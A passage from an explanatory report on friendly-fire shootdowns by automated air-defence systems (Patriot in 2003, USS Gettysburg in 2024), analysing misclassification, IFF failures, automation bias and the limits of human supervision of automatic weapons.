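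Japanese ships later resumed live practice with the gun, and *JS MYOKO PHALANX FIRING training*, from Japan's Ministry of Defense, describes an exercise by the destroyer Myōkō in August 2019. Later versions of Phalanx have an infrared camera that points where the gun points, so an operator watching the picture might see a friendly aircraft, or a ship behind a falling drone, in time to stop the gun.

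## Patriot batteries and two friendly aircraft, 2003

Public accounts of the Phalanx accidents leave out most of what the gun's computer measured and how it evaluated the target. Official inquiries give far more of this detail about Patriot, a land-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aviators.

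A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watches tracks on a display. Its computer tests tracks against criteria, as Phalanx does, but also sorts them into types, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The type helps determine whether the crew may fire. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the batteries in Iraq had to stop ballistic missiles and could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but had no air-defence role.

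In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's study of the two accidents. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

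### The Tornado and the criteria for an anti-radiation missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time, at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 m), just after it began its descent. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

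The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and criteria this broad can also match an aircraft. As a simplified example with invented speeds, suppose that one missile flies at 250 to 400 m/s and another at 700 to 900 m/s. A single range that covers both must run from 250 to 900 m/s, so it also includes speeds that neither missile uses. If designers set the limits for height and angle of descent in the same way, the criteria will also accept the height of one missile combined with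 the speed of another. A jet descending to land may match such a combination even though no single missile does.

The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrow criteria depend on good intelligence, since the system might not recognise a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. An anti-radiation missile that gets through can destroy the battery's radar. But Patriot classifies ballistic missiles separately, so tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably not have made the battery worse at its main task of protecting ground troops.

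Even with these criteria, several other safeguards could have saved the Tornado.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | The board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment did not answer | An answer would have prevented the engagement |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded | The missing codes made the accident more likely |
| Links to battalion headquarters | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States | A wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
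| Return route | Planners had not allowed for the areas the batteries could fire into | The Tornado might have taken another route |
| Procedure for aircraft without IFF | The Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed | They could not use the procedure |
| Waiting before firing | The crew fired promptly | The system would probably have reclassified the track |

The Tornado's IFF failure was hard to notice. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault, but it did not report the Tornado at all, so the lack of a logged fault is weak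 evidence that the equipment was working.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout. Mode 1 codes would have given the crew a second way to recognise the Tornado, since all Coalition aircraft used Mode 1. The codes might not have saved it, because a power failure that disabled the aircraft's Mode 4 could also have disabled its Mode 1. The board thought the poor links to headquarters might also explain the battery's difficulty in getting the codes.

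The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, not necessarily in automatic mode. The summary does not name the mode. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had its own voice and data links. They could therefore have asked about the track, but the neighbouring battery would have had to relay both the question and the answer.

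The crew had about one minute to decide, roughly ten times as long as a Phalanx operator has against a subsonic missile. More time alone would have let them avoid the error, because an anti-radiation missile keeps flying towards the radar, whereas an aircraft on its way to an airfield sooner or later changes course or levels off. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

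US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion than the British board. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, listed the IFF failure alongside the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement. Both inquiries found that the crew followed the rules. This makes the British explanation more useful, because equipment on some aircraft will always fail, and the rules allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft when its equipment did.

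### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

By 2 April, aircrew feared the Patriot batteries. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding their missiles was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 25 March, a Patriot radar had locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it without killing anyone. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes this episode and adds that Patriot radars frequently locked on to friendly aircraft.

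White's F/A-18 and another were near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what its crew took for the same missile and concluded that it was heading for them. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

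Hawley describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so units put their launchers on standby, which kept them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the track already qualified as a target, so the first available launcher fired automatically.

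Central Command's version is that a person decided to fire on the basis of false information, while Hawley's is that nobody gave an order to fire, because making the launchers ready had the same effect. The official summary may have described the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire because that was its result. Hawley interviewed people with knowledge of the accident and later discussed it with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. His account explains how the launch happened, which the summary does not, but he published it fourteen years after the event. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworded copy of a news report, mentions that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but gives no details, and such a violation would fit either version. Hawley's version is more likely, though Central Command's full report could overturn that judgement.

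### The false missile track

The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command's summary describes an aircraft that crews mistook for a missile, but does not explain how they confused it with something much faster. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference with the radar produced the track. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), such "ghost tracks" could arise when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, because their pulses could produce the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Two Phalanx guns on one ship produced false detections in a broadly similar way in the Persian Gulf in 1995.

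The false track explains the apparent speed better than mistaking an aircraft for a missile would. It also weakens the confirmation that reassured the crews. Detection by two independent radars is strong evidence that a missile exists. But if the radars were interfering with each other, a single disturbance could have put false tracks on both displays, and the second report added little to the first. The crews had no obvious way to know that the two reports might have the same cause.

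A missile fired at empty sky would normally cause no casualties. But Hawley explains that the PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two interceptors, switches to its own seeker as it nears the target and steers to hit it directly. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile and detected White's aircraft nearby. Jarrett's gun also endangered the battleship Missouri when it fired at a cloud of chaff, although its rounds were unguided.

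An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, which is impossible with a round from a gun. The Army's board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation was probably not followed.

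The public evidence doesn't settle every detail of either shootdown. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. It classed the F/A-18 as an aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile, and its public summary doesn't mention ghost tracks.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, and the batteries engaged all of them. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokeswoman who said that the batteries did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going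 to land.

The board compared those nine engagements with some 41,000 flights by Coalition aircraft over 30 days. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though the figures work out to about 4,600 to 1. With around 60 batteries in the field, Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown.

*Not by widgets alone*, a 2011 Armed Forces Journal article also by Hawley, counts eleven engagements by American units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, but in one of these an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, which did not fire. Hawley's figure is therefore the better measure of how often Patriot fired on the wrong object.

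The first of the three shortcomings the board identified was IFF. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and creating safer return corridors for aircraft. The corridors would also address the British finding that planners had ignored the batteries when they set the Tornado's route.

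The forces also lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The links that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships needed to exchange data and match tracks did not exist, though people tended to assume they did. A battery could be almost alone on the battlefield, with at best a weak connection to its own battalion. The battery that shot down the Tornado had unusually poor communications because its equipment had not arrived, but the board's finding suggests that a fully equipped battery would still have seen only part of the picture.

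The board also criticized Patriot's software and procedures for being suited to a heavy missile attack, in which crews would have little time to examine each track. The war in Iraq instead brought occasional missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with corresponding changes to software, displays and training.

### Operators trained to trust the system

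Hawley had expected accidents of this kind. In 1992, after Patriot's first combat use against Iraqi missiles, he warned Army developers about relying on its automatic mode and wrote a paper on the risks. The Army instead used less experienced crews and gave them less training. After the 2003 accidents, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley, however, thinks his field can predict only the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how often.

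Hawley's research team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and observing Patriot crews. They found that developers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for the system's mistakes. Crews had little practice at this, and their training emphasised set drills over critical thinking. General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the crews' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in.

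This work did not experimentally compare crews with different training. The observers also knew how the accidents had ended, and Hawley had a professional interest in a result that confirmed his warnings. But the British board independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust Patriot, and the Defense Science Board finished its work several months before Hawley's team delivered its first report. The conclusion is fairly secure because all three reached much the same one.

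*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, developed the software. Tests with soldiers came too late for the design to be changed easily. Operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the developers did not fix this and the Army did not teach crews about it. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information.

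That argument is stronger for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. On 2 April an experienced crew would still have seen two batteries report the same missile. But on 23 March a crew that knew about the fault would have had good reason to spend more of its minute watching the track, and the British board thought this would probably have been enough. The crew would still have had to accept some risk of being hit if the missile was real.

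### What changed afterwards

Putting the launchers on standby was the first change, and it failed within ten days. Standby did create a delay, since a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready could have fired on the false track at once. But making the launchers ready also removed the last barrier to firing. The tactical director evidently did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and did not realise how close they were to firing. In the Stark case, the captain later described the ship's gun as more ready to fire than it had been.

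After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never really tested. It was still in force in 2017.

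The Army later replaced standby with a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, launchers can stay ready under this setting, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This removes the ambiguity in the order of 2 April. It would not necessarily have saved White, because a crew confident in a false track may still consent to fire.

The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF response after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. That check would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault if the fault was already present at take-off.

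There is little evidence that the American changes worked. Hawley's team demonstrated more demanding training with an operational unit and reported good results, but the Army bought extra training equipment without restructuring the training itself. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had found that Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no error rate, so his account does not show whether the errors had become rarer.

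A later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is also inconclusive. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Neither government had explained the cause when the magazine published its article.

### How far the comparison with chaff holds

Each shootdown parallels a different possible explanation for Jarrett's burst. The Tornado was a real object descending towards the battery, and criteria written for missiles were broad enough to include it. Jarrett's gun would have made a similar error if its minimum target speed was low enough to include a drifting chaff cloud. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a track that matched no real object. Jarrett's computer would have produced something similar if it had combined several chaff clouds into one fast target.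 Tighter criteria could prevent the first kind of error but not necessarily the second, because a false track can have the same speed and course as a real missile.

An aircraft has a crew, a planned route and usually a working IFF set, so a battery can learn in several ways that it is friendly. A chaff cloud has none of these, but the crew that launched it knows when and roughly where it opened. In 2003, a minute's warning and a large military network did not help, because the relevant information never reached the people who could stop the missile. A ship's crew has far less time to ask, so it must be warned about chaff before the gun detects the cloud.

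## USS Gettysburg, 2024, and what human supervisors can catch

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and fired at another about a minute later. The crew mistook both jets, which were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile narrowly missed. Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and officers aboard the carrier had the authority to stop him. They had more information and more colleagues to ask than the operator of an automatic gun has, yet they did not prevent either shot.

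The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with names and many conclusions blacked out. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means a sailor who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until the person in charge responds.

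### The return to the carrier

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier Truman and the escorts in its strike group, but its crew had little practice working with the other ships. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

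On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg took no part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors with concerns.

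The table follows Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which gives the shootdown time in UTC and appears to use UTC for the earlier events too. The local date in the Red Sea was already 22 December.

| Time (21 December) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The group launches its strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, is down |
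| During the jets' return | A new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, and a helicopter lands on the ship |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one SM-2, a surface-to-air missile, at each of two jets |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the group's commander, gives no order to cease fire |

The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet, which had refuelled from the first shortly before, accelerated, and a second missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind. This is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet (30 m), since a Super Hornet is about 18 m long.

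It is unclear whether anyone aboard Gettysburg tried to stop the second missile in flight. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact", while the aviators said its motor burned out before it passed them and fell into the sea. Neither account says an operator stopped it. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it, according to Business Insider, which does not explain why.

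### Missing data and a false belief

A jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships and descends, as an anti-ship missile may do, so the crew relied on IFF and Link 16 to tell the two apart. Both systems had been failing for weeks. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, watchstanders describe IFF displays that showed old data or omitted replies in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that the Navy now uses.

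Other sources of information were also poor that night. Gettysburg had to reduce the coverage of its main radar while the helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead, was faulty as well. (The Aviationist reports these malfunctions but also writes that no mechanical failure contributed. It may mean only that no fault launched the missiles by itself.)

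The sailors who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF malfunction and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. To them, a jet that showed no friendly reply was an unknown object in a sky where they expected only Houthi weapons. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. If the crew had known that IFF was down, they could have inferred almost nothing from a missing reply.

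Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared before the investigation and relied on unnamed sources. According to him, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then lost track of the jet while the ship's radar coverage was reduced, and the crew labelled the jet a missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

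These details remain unconfirmed, but the account broadly fits what investigators later found. They concluded that watchstanders had "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft, and they documented faults in the IFF display and in the Link 16 messages that give an aircraft's position and identity. Eyer is less clear on whether the jet failed to send those messages or Gettysburg's computer failed to pass them on, two failures that would have looked the same to the sailors at the displays.

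Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard. Before any missile launch, the ship's system sends a Mode 5 query and blocks the launch if the target gives a valid reply. A broken IFF display or receiver disables this safeguard without any obvious sign, because a lost reply looks the same as no reply. Designers could not require a reply before firing, since a hostile missile never sends one. The safeguard therefore depends on people knowing whether the equipment works.

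The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use. The fixes should make this error less likely, but the investigators did not accept the faults as an excuse for the decision to fire, which they judged neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025).

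### The officers who could have stopped the shots

American naval groups use what Eyer calls command by negation. A subordinate commander acts on his own authority while his superiors watch, and they can overrule him at any time. The admiral and his battle watch captain, aboard Truman, could overrule the cruiser Gettysburg in this way. They had the same role as a human on the loop supervising a gun in automatic mode, since the shot went ahead unless they intervened.

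Some people on the carrier had the right information. At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what Gettysburg had reported as a missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the cruiser might be firing on its own side, but for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain did not order it to stop. According to Eyer's sources, one person aboard the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent enough to be heard over the other traffic.

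The crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to the investigation. A helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there was no warning before the shot. Both accounts could be true, because he may have been listening to a different circuit, or the calls may have come only after the first launch.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The criticism of the admiral is more telling, because the first launch had given the staff a reason to doubt Gettysburg's picture of the airspace. But they had only about a minute to work out which ship had fired, connect the voice on the radio with the symbols on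 the display and get an order through on a busy circuit.

An operator at a gun's panel can use the override himself, so the last step is much easier for him than it was for the admiral's staff, who had to pass an order to another ship. The earlier steps are harder because he has only seconds, and perhaps nobody else in the room is looking at the same track.

People can also fail to stop a mistaken shot and avoid the consequences by luck. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

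### Four steps to stop an automatic gun

To stop a wrong shot in automatic mode, an operator has to notice the track, doubt the computer's classification, find evidence against it and act before the gun fires. The officers around Gettysburg had to do the same.

| Step | What it takes at the gun | What happened in the Gettysburg case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the track | See a new symbol as soon as it appears | Ship and carrier both tracked the jets |
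| Doubt the classification | Suspect an error although the track has passed every test | The cruiser's crew expected missiles and thought their own aircraft had landed |
| Find contrary evidence | Know of a chaff launch or a friendly aircraft, or check the camera | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable, but the carrier's displays showed friendly symbols |
| Act | Use the override | The battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes |

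How many of these steps the operator can complete depends mainly on how far away the track begins. Suppose that two chaff clouds produce a false track with an apparent speed of 310 m/s, and that the gun engages at 3,600 m. If the track begins at 9,100 m, the operator has about 18 seconds. He might need three seconds to notice it, two to become suspicious, eight to call a neighbouring ship by radio and hear the answer, and one to use the override. These times are guesses, but they total 14 seconds, so he would just manage it.

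If the same track begins at 4,500 m, the operator has three seconds, enough only to notice it. Chaff from a neighbouring ship is likely to give similarly short warning. If Missouri's cloud opened inside the range at which Jarrett's gun engages, the operator had only the gun's reaction time, perhaps two seconds, and could at best have cut the burst short.

Simple probability also limits what supervision can do. Let p₁ be the chance that the operator notices the track in time, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chances that he completes each later step after completing the one before. His chance of stopping the wrong shot is

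P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each step succeeds nine times in ten, P is 0.66, so an operator who is good at every step would still let about one wrong shot in three go ahead. If he has no time to look for evidence, p₃ is close to zero, and so is P, however alert he is. If he already knows that the neighbouring ship has just launched chaff, he needs hardly any time to doubt the track or find evidence against it, so p₂ and p₃ rise to nearly one and P to about 0.81.

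He could also override the gun on suspicion alone. But he would sometimes stop it from firing at a real missile, and he has good reason to fear that mistake, because USS Stark's gun did not fire in the attack that killed 37 of its sailors. That fear may make him hesitate, and the gun will fire unless he stops it in time.

Adding supervisors helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two operators each caught 66 per cent of wrong shots and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 12 per cent. In the Gettysburg case the mistakes were not independent, because the cruiser's watchstanders relied on the same faulty IFF and people who knew better did not insist. An extra supervisor is most useful when they have a different source of information, such as a lookout or an infrared camera, and are ready to interrupt.

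### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, observed both errors in volunteers performing a simulated flight task. Those given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to announce, and did worse at monitoring than volunteers without it. They also followed its wrong prompts when fully reliable instruments contradicted the aid.

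The first of these errors resembles what happened aboard Gettysburg. The sailors relied on IFF to mark friendly aircraft and treated a missing mark as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, although no system had explicitly identified the jets as missiles. They also expected an attack, which would have biased them even with perfect equipment, so automation bias can explain only part of the mistake.

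Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the tendency on a closely related task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

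The results showed that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. If the same pattern holds for weapon crews, a short course that teaches sailors what a system can do, but not how it fails, could make them worse supervisors.

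That conclusion needs care because Horowitz and Kahn could assign advice at random but not a person's background in AI, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public, with no ship to protect. A trained operator knows the system far better but has more to lose by overruling a correct warning.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images, classified the people in them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Because the advice was random, this is good evidence that people under uncertainty give up correct judgements too easily. It is weaker evidence about CIWS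 operators, who have usually seen their system work correctly many times and so have some reason to trust it.

Participants in both experiments had to give an answer before anything happened, but an operator supervising an automatic gun agrees with the computer by doing nothing. Distraction and indecision therefore produce the same result as misplaced trust, so the experiments probably underestimate how often operators would fail to challenge a wrong classification, though neither measured this.

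### Bode and Watts on control in air defence

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts compared 28 air defence systems in service around the world and studied accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the cruiser USS Vincennes' shooting down of an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. They argue that decades of automation have reduced many operators to a minimal role, formally approving or supervising decisions they cannot judge.

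In their view, an operator who is to exercise real control must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's output. Gettysburg's watch lacked all three to some degree. It did not know that IFF was failing, it believed that the friendly aircraft had landed, and it did not question the label on the tracks.

This match supports Bode and Watts's list but complicates their argument. Gettysburg's captain had the final say, yet he lacked the knowledge to use it well. So a person who has the power to decide, as in manual mode, also needs accurate information to have control in the sense they mean. On a ship, most of that information comes through the same computers.

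Studies of accidents can show how human supervision fails, but not how often it succeeds. Accidents lead to inquiries, but when an operator stops a wrong shot, the only record may be a line in a log. The public knows that USS Chandler's captain held his fire in 1988, for example, mainly because he spoke to a newspaper.

### Supervision before the attack

Before an attack, people choose the gun's mode, its speed limits and the sectors in which it may fire, and decide where ships and aircraft will be. They can take minutes or hours over these choices, check them with colleagues and correct them. Most of the errors that led to the Gettysburg shootdown occurred at this stage.

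| Time before the shots | What people could have corrected |
|---|---|
| Months | The group exercise cut from ten days to two |
| Weeks | Repeated IFF and Link 16 failures that the strike group left largely unaddressed |
| Hours | The strike plan that Gettysburg's watch did not understand |
| Minutes | The new watch's ignorance of the IFF fault, and the belief that all aircraft had landed |
| About a minute or less | The decisions to fire |

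A correction at any of the earlier stages might have saved the jet without requiring anyone to react quickly. A one-sentence warning from the outgoing watch that IFF was unreliable would have given the new operators a reason to look for other evidence before they called an unknown track a missile. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, similarly wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more.

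The same reasoning applies to the gun accidents, where crews could have taken precautions that didn't require anyone to react faster than the gun. Yūgiri's officers could have agreed beforehand to hold fire until the towing aircraft had passed, and Missouri's crew could have warned Jarrett before launching chaff.

Early supervision has its own weakness, because the situation can change after people have made their choices. On 21 December the Houthis responded early and commanders gave some jets a new task, so even a crew that had studied the original plan would have needed an update. A gun set correctly for open sea at noon may be dangerous an hour later if a friendly ship has moved into its line of fire. Somebody has to notice such changes and reconsider the settings, which a person can do because ships move slowly compared with missiles.

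Chaff is a harder case because a crew launches it within seconds of an alarm, when a neighbouring ship may have its gun in automatic mode for the same alarm. The two crews can agree beforehand how to announce a launch, but the announcement still has to get through at the busiest moment. Aboard Gettysburg, voice warnings failed at such a moment.

### Repeated fire and responsibility

An operator who cannot prevent the first burst can still prevent the next one. If he stops a continuous burst after five seconds, 1,175 of the gun's 1,550 rounds remain. If the gun fires in short bursts, he may have several seconds between them to hear a protest from the neighbouring ship. Being able to stop the gun matters particularly for chaff, because a cloud can hang in the air for minutes, rather than the seconds a missile takes to hit or miss, and the gun could engage it again whenever its echoes produced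 another suitable track.

Supervision of this kind is easier because the first burst is a warning. From it, the operator learns that a track exists and that the gun has classified it as a threat, and others may see from its effects that something is wrong. The Gettysburg case partly supports this, since the ship did not fire at the third aircraft it had targeted, though the reason is unknown. But it did fire at the second, despite what the first launch had revealed, so people need to decide in advance what will make them stop.

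A human supervisor also keeps a person answerable for the weapon, apart from any legal requirement for human judgment. The investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible even though faulty equipment had misled him, because they found that he had been able to understand and mitigate both the poor condition of IFF and Link 16 and the weak performance of the watch. This is a fair basis for responsibility, since he had days to learn the state of his ship. An operator who sees a false track for two seconds has no real chance to prevent the error.

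Holding one person responsible can also hide the part others played. Eyer recalls that staff officers used to call a ship's captain "the sacrificial captain", because blaming him prevented questions about everyone else. The investigation described failures at several levels, from the watch to the admiral, but the Navy kept the names and punishments secret. A senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish the results "to the world". Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. The published report does not settle whether it was a punishment.

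## How often these weapons are wrong and when firing is justified

A captain who puts a gun in automatic mode needs to know how often it will fire on the wrong object. There appears to be no public figure for how often Phalanx or any other CIWS fires on chaff. The best published figures are for false tracks, not shots, and come from tests of a ground radar that supplies targets to the land-based version of Phalanx. How sure a captain should be before firing depends on how much harm would result from firing on a non-threat and from failing to fire on a real threat.

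### False alarms, false tracks and false engagements

A false alarm is a single radar detection not caused by a threat. A false track is a series of false alarms that a computer joins and classifies as a threat. A false engagement occurs only if the weapon then fires. A gun could produce thousands of false alarms without firing by mistake, because most never form a track, and the gun may not fire on a false track if the object is out of range or the operator declines to shoot.

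The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the 2003 war, American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, which is the relevant rate for an officer judging how far to trust a launch. A pilot needs the risk per flight, which was about one in 20,000 across some 41,000 Coalition flights.

The public evidence on Phalanx is mostly about false alarms. Rzemien and Roulette explained why its search radar produced them near land and in rough seas, but did not publish how many occurred per hour or how many became tracks.

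DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has published little more about the shipboard systems. In *CIWS*, its assessment of the missile-armed SeaRAM, the office objected that the Navy had put the weapon on destroyers without operational testing. The Navy ran its own tests between December 2015 and March 2016, but DOT&E found that they produced too little data to quantify how well SeaRAM would protect a destroyer. Such limited data are also unlikely to show how often the weapon would fire on something harmless.

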